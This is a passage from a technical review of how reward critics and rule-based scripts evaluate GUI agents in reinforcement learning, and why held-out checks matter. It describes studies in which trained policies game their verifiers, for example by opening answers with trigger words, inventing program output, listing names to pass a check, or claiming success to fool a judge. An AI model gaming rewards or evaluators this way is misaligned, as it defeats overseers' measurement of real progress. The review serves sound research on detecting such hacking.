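These figures may not hold for phones or desktops. One of the five benchmarks, WebArena, has 812 tasks on simulated websites but only five evaluation functions, compared with 134 for OSWorld's 369 tasks. WebArena's scripts mostly compare web addresses and text, which probably explains some of the missed successes. Scripts written for individual tasks may miss fewer.

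Wan and colleagues ran a smaller check on a wider range of software. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a judge on OmniGUIRewardBench, the collection of script-labelled runs on which Li and colleagues had tested OS-Themis. Codex and the scripts disagreed on 71 runs. A person reviewed those runs without knowing which verdict came from which evaluator, and agreed with Codex on 48 and with the scripts on 23. If the two were equally likely to be right, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

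Wan and colleagues put the collection at about a thousand runs, so the 48 apparent script errors are less than 5 percent of it. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the runs on which Codex and the scripts agreed, and both may be wrong on some of those. The total also doesn't show how many of the 48 were successes the scripts missed and how many were failures they accepted.

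The human verdicts could also be wrong. In the related reviews that Wan and colleagues describe, the reviewer sees the instruction, the screenshots and the actions, just as a critic does. If the decisive fact is in a file that never appears on the screen, the script has better evidence than the reviewer. In some of the 48 verdicts in Codex's favor, the person and Codex may therefore have made the same mistake.

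### When scripts supply the labels for testing critics

Most runs in AndroidWorld and OSWorld have no human label, so researchers often treat the script's verdict as the correct answer when they test a critic. On OmniGUIRewardBench, the scripts have 100 percent precision and recall because they produced the labels. A critic therefore cannot score higher than the scripts, and it loses points whenever it correctly judges a run that the script got wrong.

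The distortion can be large even for a perfect critic. Suppose one judged the 1,000 web runs in the first table and was scored against the script's verdicts. It would accept all 270 real successes, but the script accepts only 151 of them, so the critic's measured precision would be 151 / 270, or 56 percent, which is the script's own recall. The critic would also reject the 29 failures among the 180 runs that the script accepts, so its measured recall would be 151 / 180, or 84 percent, which is the script's own precision.

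This perfect critic would also look lenient because it would accept 119 of the 820 runs that the script rejects. Its apparent false-positive rate would be 15 percent, although its real rate is zero.

The same problem affects the comparison between critics and scripts on desktop tasks. In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with the benchmarks' scripts on roughly a quarter of desktop verdicts. Agreement was higher on the web and close to 90 percent on phones. In 88 percent of the judges' apparent errors on OSWorld, the judge accepted a run that the script had rejected. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on desktop tasks to lenient judges, but caution that the scripts are imperfect and that the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the agreement rate.

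Their explanation is plausible, because most of these judges were also too lenient on runs with human labels. The apparent errors were most common on long runs and in applications where the outcome is hard to verify. In those cases a judge can easily miss a failure, but a script's author can also easily overlook a valid result. Only a human review of the disputed runs could show how much of the disagreement comes from the judges' errors and how much from the scripts'.

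Label errors matter most when two critics have similar scores. On OmniGUIRewardBench, SeekJudge-9B leads CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini by 1.3 points on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. The 48 apparent label errors could create or hide a lead of that size. On AgentRewardBench, which has human labels, the lead is 14 points. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the labels may account for only part of the difference between the leads.

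Human labels avoid the circularity, but they can still be wrong. Wan and colleagues had an annotator check every label twice in their set of 278 difficult runs. Codex then flagged 51 labels as suspicious, and two annotators corrected 12 of them. An independent expert who judged all 278 runs without seeing the labels agreed with 81 percent of them.

A script's verdict is therefore a second, fallible measurement of the run. It is useful alongside a critic because the two make different errors. On the web tasks, the scripts' errors were mostly real successes marked as failures, while most of the general models that Sun and colleagues tested as judges were more likely to accept failures.

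## What it means to hold the rule-based evaluator out of training

A second measurement works as a check only if it is not used in training. A *held-out evaluator* is one whose verdicts never enter the reward. When the scripts are held out, the critic scores every training run, and GRPO computes the advantages from the critic's scores alone. The scripts also score runs, but researchers use those verdicts only to see whether the agent is improving. They can then track two pass rates: *C*, the share of runs the critic accepts, and *V*, the share the scripts accept.

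### Held-out evaluators and held-out tasks

Held-out tasks are tasks that the policy never practises, and they guard against a different problem. A policy may learn routes that work only on the tasks it has practised. It may also *exploit the critic*, which means raising C through behaviour that the critic accepts but that does not complete the task. What a measurement can detect depends on both the evaluator and the tasks:

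| Evaluator | Tasks the policy practises | Tasks the policy never practises |
|---|---|---|
| Training critic | Shows whether the policy earns more reward, but detects neither problem | Detects skills that fail on new tasks, but misses tricks that fool the critic everywhere |
| Held-out scripts | Detect exploitation of the critic, but miss skills that fail on new tasks | Respond to both problems, but a flat score does not show which one is the cause |

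Some projects hold out the evaluator but not the test tasks. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy in two stages, first on model-generated tasks and then on the benchmark's test tasks. A vision-language model supplies the reward in both stages, and the benchmark's scripts only measure the result. The scripts' scores can show whether the policy has fooled the model that rewards it, but after the second stage they can't show how well the policy would do on unfamiliar tasks.

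In *GSAR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to the opposite case. Their critic compares the phone's screen with a marked-up screenshot of the correct final state. They built a benchmark of 86 tasks, trained on half of them, and measured success both manually and with the critic. On the other half, the critic's score could show whether the agents had memorized routes, but only the manual assessment could show whether they had learned to fool the critic. They also tested their agents on AndroidWorld, where the scripts provide an independent check.

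Running the scripts on tasks the agent did not train on gives the best evidence that it has become more useful. Running them on the training tasks is better for finding out what went wrong, because C and V are then measured on exactly the same runs.

### Why a rise in both scores is evidence of progress

The argument for the split assumes that training optimizes the policy only for the critic's reward and that the scripts make different mistakes from the critic. If both assumptions hold, behavior that the critic wrongly rewards will usually fail the scripts' checks, so when C and V rise together, the agent has probably improved.

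Suppose a policy learns a trick that makes the critic accept 30 more of every 100 runs, all of which are still failures, so C rises by 30 points. If the scripts wrongly accept 4 percent of failures, as they did on Lù and Kazemnejad's web runs, and the trick does not affect them, they accept about one of the 30 both before and after, and V does not change. If the trick also makes the scripts accept half of these failures, they accept 15 instead of about one, and V rises by about 14 points with no real progress. A rise in both C and V can therefore mislead, but only to the extent that the same behaviour makes both evaluators accept failures.

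The argument is strongest when the held-out evaluator makes no mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) comes close to this ideal. It trains a four-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened verifiers, while an exact verifier, kept out of the reward, scores every rollout. In every replication, training on one of the weakened verifiers gave the policy less true reward than training on the exact one, and the exact verifier's scores showed the loss at each step.

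Researchers can't replace an outside check with a closer look at the training logs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a fixed verifier that gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 and accepts every correct answer. The verifier gives the same rewards whether everything it accepts is correct or some of it is wrong, so the answers, gradients and updated weights follow the same distribution in both cases. No method that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart, or guarantee to reduce the accepted errors without also reducing the correct answers.

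The proof rules out a guarantee, but signals from inside training can still be useful. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions. One model supplied the reward by grading each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded answers for evaluation only. The researchers also measured how much less likely the policy was to write its rubric-guided answers when it could not see the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, but they needed the held-out panel to find out that the measure worked.

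### Does training push only toward the critic's approval?

This premise matters because a script is a trustworthy check only while the policy has no incentive to exploit its mistakes. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) shows what can happen when a rule-based verifier supplies the reward. In its puzzles, some trains go east and others go west, and the model has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". A program checks whether the rule gives every listed train the right direction. The model can pass without finding such a rule by listing the eastbound trains by name.

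A second program renames the trains and checks the answer again, so a real rule still passes but a list of names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, each on one program's verdicts. In the copy trained on the simple check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The simple check's score then kept rising while the renaming check's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the copy trained on the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

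The flawed verifier here was ordinary code, with no model that could misread an answer. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to exploit even a fixed rule when trained on it, and that a second rule kept out of the reward can expose the exploitation. It covers only one kind of text puzzle, so it does not show how quickly a GUI agent would find a script's weaknesses.

Holding the scripts out of training removes the direct incentive to exploit their mistakes, but a critic that makes the same mistakes can still push the policy toward them. OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks are a plausible example. If a critic too readily accepts the claim that a task can't be done, the policy learns to give up, and the scripts then pass it on all 30. The policy would also fail more of the possible tasks, so its average score might not rise, but its higher score on the impossible tasks would look like a new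 ability to recognize them.

Using the scripts to choose which saved version of the policy to keep also lets their mistakes influence the result, even though the scripts don't affect any update.

### Do scripts and critics make different mistakes?

Two evaluators of the same kind may be too similar for one to catch the other's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak grader gave about seven times as many credits that the whole panel rejected, but both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Across all runs, 36 percent of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a requirement, 35 percent to answers that left the required content unstated, and 29 percent to answers that were on topic but did not make the required point. A critic from another company might therefore accept many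 of the same failures. Mistakes that the panel shared would not appear in these figures.

A script that reads a file or database checks the stored data instead of the screen, so it can't mistake an unsaved note for a saved one just because the screen looks right. This makes it a more independent check than a second vision-language model would be, even if that model is more accurate on average.

Scripts and critics can still make the same errors, because both are based on the same instruction and may not check for what it leaves out. For example, AndroidWorld's text-message check doesn't detect extra copies sent to other people, and a critic that checks only for evidence of the requested message would miss them too.

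Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar effect in their text experiments. With the strong grader, the training reward and the panel's score rose together. But strong models that judged the answers without the rubric preferred those of the original policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The grader and the panel agreed because they used the same criteria, and those criteria left out much of what makes an answer good.

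When a GUI agent's rule-based score rises along with the critic's reward, that is good evidence that the policy more often reaches the end state that the scripts check, but weak evidence about side effects, wasted steps or anything else that neither evaluator measures.

### How OS-Themis was trained and tested

Li and colleagues used Qwen3-VL models in every role. The 235-billion-parameter version generated the phone tasks, the 4-billion and 8-billion versions were the policies, and OS-Themis ran on either the 8-billion or the 235-billion version. The policy received OS-Themis's reward, minus one point when its output did not follow the required format. This penalty does not depend on the scripts, so it does not weaken them as a check.

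Li and colleagues trained for four episodes. If an episode is one pass through the 96 training tasks, with four attempts at each, every policy learned from about 1,500 runs. They turned off the KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage the policy from drifting far from the original model. Without it, the policy can explore more freely, but it can also more easily learn behavior that the critic wrongly accepts. The penalty would have been only a partial safeguard because it restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones.

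They then tested the trained policies on AndroidWorld, whose scripts had not supplied any of the training reward. The table shows the share of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks that each policy passed.

| Source of the training reward | 4B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI with Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9% | 53.4% |
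| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3% | 54.7% |

Every reward source improved both policies, and OS-Themis improved them most. With the larger critic model, its gains were 6.0 and 7.1 points, or roughly seven and eight AndroidWorld tasks at about 0.9 points each. Replacing the critic's large model with the small one lowered the 4B policy's score by only 0.4 points, which is less than one task. Li and colleagues report one score for each combination, so differences this small mean little.

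The comparison may also be unfair to ZeroGUI. Yang, Su and colleagues describe an evaluator that sees every screenshot, ignores the agent's own text and takes a vote over several verdicts. When Li and colleagues tested ZeroGUI on recorded runs, they gave it only the last two screenshots. If they also used this two-screenshot version in training, the original evaluator might have produced a better policy.

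Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment with the 4B policy. They trained it for one pass over 1,024 tasks generated from templates, again with four attempts per task. This time they used a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.005) to keep the policy close to the original model. They evaluated it at nine points, from before training to after all 1,024 tasks, on AndroidWorld and on 128 separate validation tasks. The final policy passed 55.6 percent of AndroidWorld tasks, 10.3 percentage points more than the original. The extra tasks probably helped, but the KL penalty and the number of passes also changed, so comparing this result with the 96-task result does not isolate the effect of adding tasks.

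The AndroidWorld results come from a held-out evaluator on tasks outside the training set. A policy that had only learned to exploit OS-Themis's errors should not have improved there, so the gains are good evidence of real progress. Li and colleagues don't report how much OS-Themis's own score rose on the same runs, so the results don't show how much the policy also learned to exploit those errors.

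### The mixed validation score

The validation curves are a weaker check than the AndroidWorld results because they average rewards from the scripts on some tasks with rewards from the training critic on others.

An average like this can rise even if the scripts' pass rate doesn't. Suppose scripts judge 40 of the 64 validation tasks and the critic judges 24, and both pass rates start at 40 percent. If the policy learns to produce results that the critic wrongly passes, the critic's pass rate could rise to 70 percent while the scripts' rate stays the same. The combined score would then rise from 40 to about 51 percent. The paper does not give the real split, though it describes the scripts as the main evaluator. The more tasks the critic judges, the more its mistakes can affect the curve.

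Plotting the two parts separately would only partly solve the problem, because they cover different tasks. If the critic's part rose faster, that might be because its tasks were easier to learn. Both evaluators have to score the same runs to show whether this is the reason.

It also matters who wrote the validation scripts, and Li and colleagues do not say. By their description, the project's public code is a pipeline for scoring recorded runs, with no training code or validation scripts, so it does not answer the question either. Scripts that people wrote independently are likely to catch the critic's misreadings. But if one model invented the tasks, wrote the scripts and also runs the critic, the same misunderstanding of what a task requires could affect all three.

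Model-written scripts can also be wrong in simpler ways. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a system in which one model prepares tasks and another writes the scripts that check them. In early versions, the second model could see the code that set up the task and produced the correct result. Some of its scripts then marked a result as verified without checking it, and others gave credit if a file existed, without checking its contents. The released system hides that code from the second model and automatically rejects scripts with these patterns.

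### How scripts can influence the critic

The critic can still depend on the scripts even when they are kept out of the reward calculation. Researchers often use script verdicts while building the critic, so it can learn to reward or punish some of the same things the scripts do. C and V then agree partly because the critic has learned from the scripts.

In OS-Themis, the evaluation scripts influenced training through the critic's design. Li and colleagues chose the strict Reviewer by comparing versions on script-labelled runs, 188 of which came from AndroidWorld, the benchmark they later used for testing. They also repeatedly revised the prompts in response to errors in their experiments, but they don't say which labels they used to identify those errors. A few design choices carry little information about individual scripts, so this influence is unlikely to explain a gain of six or seven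 points. It could still make the critic as strict as the scripts, including where the scripts wrongly reject good runs.

Using one model family throughout creates a different problem. Qwen3-VL-235B generated the tasks and powered the strongest critic, and smaller Qwen3-VL models were the policies. This doesn't leak the scripts' verdicts to the critic, but the critic may interpret the tasks and the agent's explanations unusually easily. It may also interpret an unclear instruction the same way the policy does, even if a human user would have meant something else. AndroidWorld's tasks come from a different source, so they test for this better than the generated validation tasks do.

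SeekJudge has a more direct link through its *calibrator*, the small statistical model that produces the trajectory score. Wan and colleagues fitted it to roughly 1,000 script-labelled runs from the same three OSWorld domains that they used for reinforcement learning. The calibrator learns how to weight five scores, such as completion progress, to predict the scripts' labels. If the scripts grade some kind of run especially strictly, the calibrator can lower the reward for such runs too.

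Several features limit how much the calibrator can copy. It sees only the five scores, not the task, so it can't memorize which answer a particular script expects. Each score can affect the reward in only one direction, so more progress, for example, can never lower it. Wan and colleagues also froze the calibrator before training, so it received no script verdicts on the policy's later behaviour.

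To test whether SeekJudge's results depend on this fit, Wan and colleagues trained one policy with a different calibrator, which they had fitted to recorded runs from three benchmarks. They used the UI-TARS-1.5-7B model on tasks in Impress, the presentation program. The scripts measured these success rates on the test tasks:

| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, calibrator fitted to other recorded runs | 36.5% |
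| SeekJudge, calibrator fitted to the untrained policy's runs | 38.8% |

The policy still did 6.1 points better than one trained on the scripts' verdicts, so most of SeekJudge's advantage in this setting does not come from the special fit. The 2.3-point difference between the two calibrators could easily be noise, because repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, which gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of almost 3.

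The control only partly removes the scripts' influence. Two of the three benchmarks used to fit the alternative calibrator have human labels, but the third, OmniGUIRewardBench, has script labels, and 741 of its 1,409 runs come from OSWorld. A calibrator fitted only to human labels would have been a cleaner test. Wan and colleagues fitted one to their 278 human-labelled runs, and its F1 on OmniGUIRewardBench was 85.0, compared with 85.3 for one fitted to that benchmark's own labels. The source of the labels seems to make little difference to the calibrator, but the team reports no policy trained with the calibrator fitted only to human labels.

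The control compares the success of the trained policies. It was not designed to test whether the calibrator also makes C and V move together more closely. Wan and colleagues measured that on a different model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and only with the calibrator fitted to the scripts' verdicts. The rival critics, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, gave their ordinary yes-or-no verdicts without such a fit, so a smaller gap for SeekJudge may partly reflect this advantage.

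All these links are much weaker than the one created by training a critic directly on thousands of script verdicts. Such a critic would learn the scripts' systematic mistakes along with their correct judgments. It might agree with the scripts almost perfectly, and a rise in both scores would then be little better evidence that the agent had improved than a rise in one.

### Using scripts for the reward and the critic for the check

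Scripts rarely accept failed runs, and accepting them is the error that does the most damage in training. This suggests reversing the roles by using the scripts for the reward and the critic for validation.

The main obstacle is the number of tasks. Training needs many varied tasks, each with a reward, while validation can work with far fewer. At the two hours per task that OSWorld's developers needed, writing separate checks for 1,024 training tasks would take about 2,000 hours, and checks for 64 validation tasks about 130. Templates would reduce the work, but also the variety that makes a large training set valuable. Systems like CUA-Gym may eventually make checks easy to produce, but someone would then have to find out how often the model-written ones are wrong.

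With the reversal, the policy also gains from every weakness in the scripts, as in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, and V is no longer an independent measurement. When Wan and colleagues trained policies on OSWorld's scripts, those policies had the highest script scores on the training tasks but did worse than SeekJudge's on the test tasks. This could be ordinary overfitting to a small task set, or the policies may have learned peculiarities of the scripts.

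Evidence from outside GUI work points to a trade-off between rule-based and learned rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, includes an experiment by Huang that compared a rule-based reward with a fine-tuned judge model. The rules were too restrictive, and training on them led to a lower final result. The judge became unreliable after long training, and its reward diverged from the true score at around step 450. A held-out check can catch this kind of failure.

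A rule-based evaluator that is combined with a learned critic in the reward can no longer serve as an independent check on that reward. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, the verifier uses fixed rules for some conditions and a language model for others. When this verifier supplied the reward, the policy learned to write unusual text that led the judging language model to accept failures. Adding a check on the style of the text stopped this. The verifier's rules had not prevented the exploit, and they could not independently check for it because they were part of the reward.

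Training on scripts and validating with a critic makes sense where reliable scripts are plentiful. A critic that has no influence on training keeps roughly its ordinary accuracy, since the policy isn't trained to satisfy it, and it can identify good runs that the scripts reject. But critics are more likely to accept a failure that looks like a success, so a critic is less likely to detect that a policy is exploiting a loophole in a script if the final screen looks convincing. With only a hundred or so scripted tasks, a developer gets more from the scripts by keeping them for validation.

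## Why the critic's score and true success can come apart

Keeping the rule-based evaluators for validation is useful only if the critic's pass rate can rise without a matching rise in true success. If the critic's error rates stay constant during training, its pass rate rises with true success, but more slowly. The two diverge widely when the critic's mistakes become more common as the policy changes.

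### The pass rate of an imperfect critic

In an appendix to *OS-Themis*, Li and colleagues treat every run as either a success or a failure. Let *p* be the true success rate, the share of the policy's runs that really did what the instruction asked. The critic accepts a share ρ of the successes and a share α of the failures, so its pass rate is

*C* = ρ*p* + α(1 − *p*) = α + (ρ − α)*p*

On its benchmark, OS-Themis accepted 576 of the 700 successful runs, so ρ is 82.3 percent. Its precision was 92.8 percent, so it must also have accepted about 45 of the 709 failed runs, which makes α 6.3 percent.

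If one run in ten succeeds, a critic with these rates accepts 13.9 percent of runs. If nine in ten succeed, it accepts 74.7 percent. The critic overstates the success of weak policies, those with *p* below about 26 percent, and understates the success of stronger ones. Some gap between *C* and *p* at any one moment is normal for an imperfect critic, so how they change over time is more informative.

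When *p* rises by one point, *C* rises by ρ − α points, the margin. Li and colleagues show that the margin scales down the expected policy update by the same factor. OS-Themis has a margin of 76 points, so it produces about three-quarters of the expected update toward success that a perfect critic would, and DigiRL produces about a third.

### Trading recall for precision

Precision follows from Bayes' rule:

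Precision = ρ*p* / (ρ*p* + α(1 − *p*))

This is why OS-Themis's precision falls to 59 percent when only one run in ten succeeds. Reducing α helps most in that situation because most runs are failures that the critic could accept by mistake.

Making a critic stricter usually lowers both its recall, ρ, and its false-positive rate, α. Li and colleagues show that if recall falls by δ and the false-positive rate falls by Δ, precision rises when ρΔ > αδ, while the margin rises only when Δ > δ. For a reasonably good critic, ρ is much larger than α, so the precision condition is far easier to meet. Adding the Reviewer to OS-Themis lowered recall by 6.1 points and the false-positive rate by 8.3 points. This met the precision condition by a factor of about eight, but the margin condition by a factor of only about 1.4.

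A developer can therefore raise precision while weakening the training signal. If lowering OS-Themis's false positive rate by 2 points also lowered its recall by another 10 points, its precision at a 10 percent success rate would rise from 59 to 65 percent, but its margin would fall from 76 to 68 points.

One extreme version of OS-Themis removes the Judge and accepts a run only if every milestone passes. The table compares it with the other versions. The last two columns assume that each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success.

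| Version | Recall (ρ) | False-positive rate (α) | Margin | Precision on the benchmark | Precision at *p* = 10% | Groups of four with no accepted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.3% | 6.3% | 76 | 93% | 59% | 55% |
| Without the Reviewer | 88.4% | 14.6% | 74 | 86% | 40% | 37% |
| Without the Judge | 5.0% | 0.6% | 4 | 90% | 49% | 96% |

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group with no accepted run. Even a perfect critic would accept no run in 66 percent of these groups, so some waste is unavoidable at this success rate. Without the Judge, however, nearly every group is wasted, and half of the few accepted runs are failures. Li and colleagues argue for more precision only once recall is "sufficiently high", but they don't specify how high.

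### What fixed error rates rule out

If ρ and α stay fixed, *C* changes by the margin times the change in *p*. The margin cannot exceed 1, so *C* cannot rise faster than *p*. If *C* does rise faster, the critic's error rates have changed along with the policy.

Suppose true success rises from 10 to 30 percent. At fixed rates, OS-Themis's pass rate would rise by 15 points, from 13.9 to 29.1 percent. If it instead reaches 43.9 percent, the extra 15 points must come from changes in recall or in the false-positive rate:

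change in *C* = (ρ − α) × change in *p* + *p*′ × change in ρ + (1 − *p*′) × change in α

Here ρ and α are the starting rates, and *p*′ is the success rate at the end.

Recall may have risen harmlessly because the policy learned to leave clearer evidence of its successes, for example by reopening a saved file before it stops. But raising recall from 82 percent to 100 would add only about 5 points here. The false-positive rate must have risen from 6 percent to at least 20 to account for the rest, or to 27 if recall did not change.

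The bound holds for each task, but can fail for an average over tasks if the policy gets worse at some of them. For example, a critic might judge half the tasks perfectly and accept runs on the other half at random. If success rises by 10 points on the first half and falls by 10 on the second, *p* stays level while *C* rises by 5 points. The bound also concerns *p*, which nobody observes directly, and scripts that miss real successes make *V* rise more slowly than *p* as well.

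### Random errors mostly slow learning

Whether the error rates stay fixed depends on what causes the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is truly correct, so the policy cannot change how often such errors occur among its successes or among its failures. A *systematic* error depends on features of the task or the output, such as a particular word, so its frequency can change as the policy's behaviour changes.

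Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what random errors do under GRPO. A success has an expected reward of ρ and a failure α. Subtracting the group's mean leaves the difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, gives the gap between their average advantages:

average advantage of a success − average advantage of a failure = (ρ − α) / σ

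The policy improves when the margin is positive, drifts when it is zero, and unlearns the task when it is negative. Rad and colleagues observed all three when they deliberately corrupted the rewards used to train a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. In their mathematical model, any positive margin leads to the same final accuracy, and noise affects only how long it takes to get there.

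That conclusion assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. *Checking the Checkers* points out that, under the same analysis, a policy trained with a KL penalty settles at a level that depends on the margin, so longer training may not close the gap. In principle, this applies to Li and colleagues' largest run, which used a weak KL penalty.

The formula also assumes a large group. In groups of four, the size Li and colleagues used, the same calculation replaces 1/σ with a factor that is always between about 1.6 and 1.7. The expected update then depends almost entirely on the margin, and it matters little whether a given margin comes from few false positives or from high recall.

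Experiments suggest, however, that false acceptances do slightly more harm than false rejections. At a margin of 30 points, Rad and colleagues' models reached 16.0 percent when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 percent when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 percent without noise. *Checking the Checkers* lists whether to maximize precision or the margin as an open disagreement.

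### How much random noise a policy tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how noise in the reward affects models that learn to write short Python programs. The reward came from unit tests. The researchers flipped some of the test results during training and used the correct tests to score the trained models on 90 validation problems.

In the main experiment, they flipped the results of a whole group of attempts at once. Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 without noise. Its score stayed within one point of that when up to 20 percent of groups were flipped, fell by two points at 30 percent, and dropped sharply at 40 percent and above. The estimates are imprecise. At 20 percent noise, the confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

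Flipping a whole group is an unusually mild kind of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group but still separates successes from failures, so the average update still points in the correct direction. At 20 percent noise, 80 percent of groups push training the right way and 20 percent push it the opposite way, leaving 60 percent of the original signal. When attempts flip separately, a failure can rank above a success in the same group. The table shows the final scores with 10 percent noise of each kind.

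| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results across the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one attempt | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of these settings had only one or two training runs, but both models did worse when the noise changed the order within groups. A GUI critic judges each run separately, so many of its errors should resemble the last two rows, where 10 percent noise lowered performance by two to five points. The tolerance of 20 or 30 percent from the main experiment is therefore a poor guide to how inaccurate a GUI critic can be without hurting training.

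Plesner and colleagues also varied the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately, but that experiment cannot settle the dispute over precision. They applied the errors to whole groups, and swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged.

They then replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's true score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but with a four-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90 percent of the correct results, so high recall did not prevent the decline. The comparison has only one run per judge, and the judge scored training problems while the tests scored validation problems. Still, if the judge's errors were random and its margin positive, we would not expect the true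 score to fall while the reward rose.

### Systematic errors can grow during training

The false-positive rate α is an average over kinds of failure. If kind *k* makes up a share *s*ₖ of the failures and the critic accepts a share *a*ₖ of them, then α is the sum of *s*ₖ*a*ₖ over all kinds. If the critic's errors are random, every *a*ₖ is the same, so α doesn't change when the mix of failures changes. If the errors are systematic, α rises as the policy's failures shift toward the kinds that the critic accepts most often.

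GRPO encourages that shift because any behaviour that the critic accepts more often than average has a positive expected advantage. Suppose OS-Themis always accepts one rare kind of failure. That failure has an expected reward of 1, while a real success has an expected reward of only 0.823 because the critic rejects some successes. The policy succeeds far more often than it fails in this way, so early training mainly reinforces real success. But as *C* approaches 82 percent, the advantage of a real success approaches zero, while the accepted failure still has a positive advantage. *C* and *p* could therefore rise together for a long time before they diverge.

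Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic answers to see which ones models would learn to exploit. They trained models on the flawed checker for 500 steps and also scored every answer with the correct one.

| Planted error | What the policy learned | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | To use other formats | Slower rise, similar final level |
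| Rejects correct answers in English | To answer in Chinese, or to confuse the language detector | Longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | To give approximate answers | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To open with that word and then solve the problem | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write code-like text with an invented result | Falls almost to zero |

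*Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracy of 85.6 percent with the correct checker, 64.3 percent with one that rewards the word "Certainly", and 0.6 percent with one that rewards "python". The policy could write "Certainly" before sound arithmetic, so rewarding the word did not penalize correct work. The policy stopped improving because almost every answer soon got full reward, so the reward no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was far lower with "python" because the policy stopped calculating and made up the output of a program it had never run.

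Across many planted trigger phrases, how often the phrase appeared at the start and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average largely predicted the outcome. Common phrases that went with bad answers led to collapse, while those that went with good answers usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with bad answers tended to die out.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the trained models' quality. A checker that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct value made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it produced worse models. For the same reason, a benchmark that measures a critic's α on recorded runs could rank two critics in the wrong order.

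### When a policy finds a judge's bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with a language model as the judge. A 27-billion-parameter model scored answers against a rubric, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had one chosen feature (particular words, a certain format, a blessing, or self-praise). The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter policy on the combined score and separately tracked the score without the bonus.

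Each of the four biases was tested on two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the combined score diverged from the clean one, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two settings, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus, perhaps because it almost never produced the rewarded feature by chance.

The policy exploited a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. On the instruction-following dataset, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful ones. Ordinary training on the task seems to spread features associated with success, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. The pattern is only suggestive because there were just six exploited settings.

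Once the policy had found a bias, its ability to produce the feature affected how quickly exploitation grew. When asked directly, it could include the favoured words every time but got the required format right in only 66 percent of attempts, and its use of that format grew more slowly.

Claiming success in the closing text is a likely way for a GUI agent to exploit the critic. It takes no new skill, applies to every task, and already accompanies many real successes. Sun and colleagues found that general judges rely heavily on the agent's text and most often err by accepting incomplete tasks. If a confident claim makes acceptance more likely, a policy can easily raise *C* by making one. This is harder when the critic checks the claim against screenshots, though a policy could still learn to end on a screen that looks right.

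### A leaky test suite that did little damage

Systematic false positives do not always grow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the flaws in a real set of programming tests instead of planting new ones. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, averages about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version with about 105 tests per problem catches many of these programs.

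Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems for 400 steps, using either the original tests or the extended ones as the reward, with five random seeds for each. Zhang fixed the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before the results came in. The original tests, which were weaker, inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out problems, the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the models trained on the extended tests, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap.

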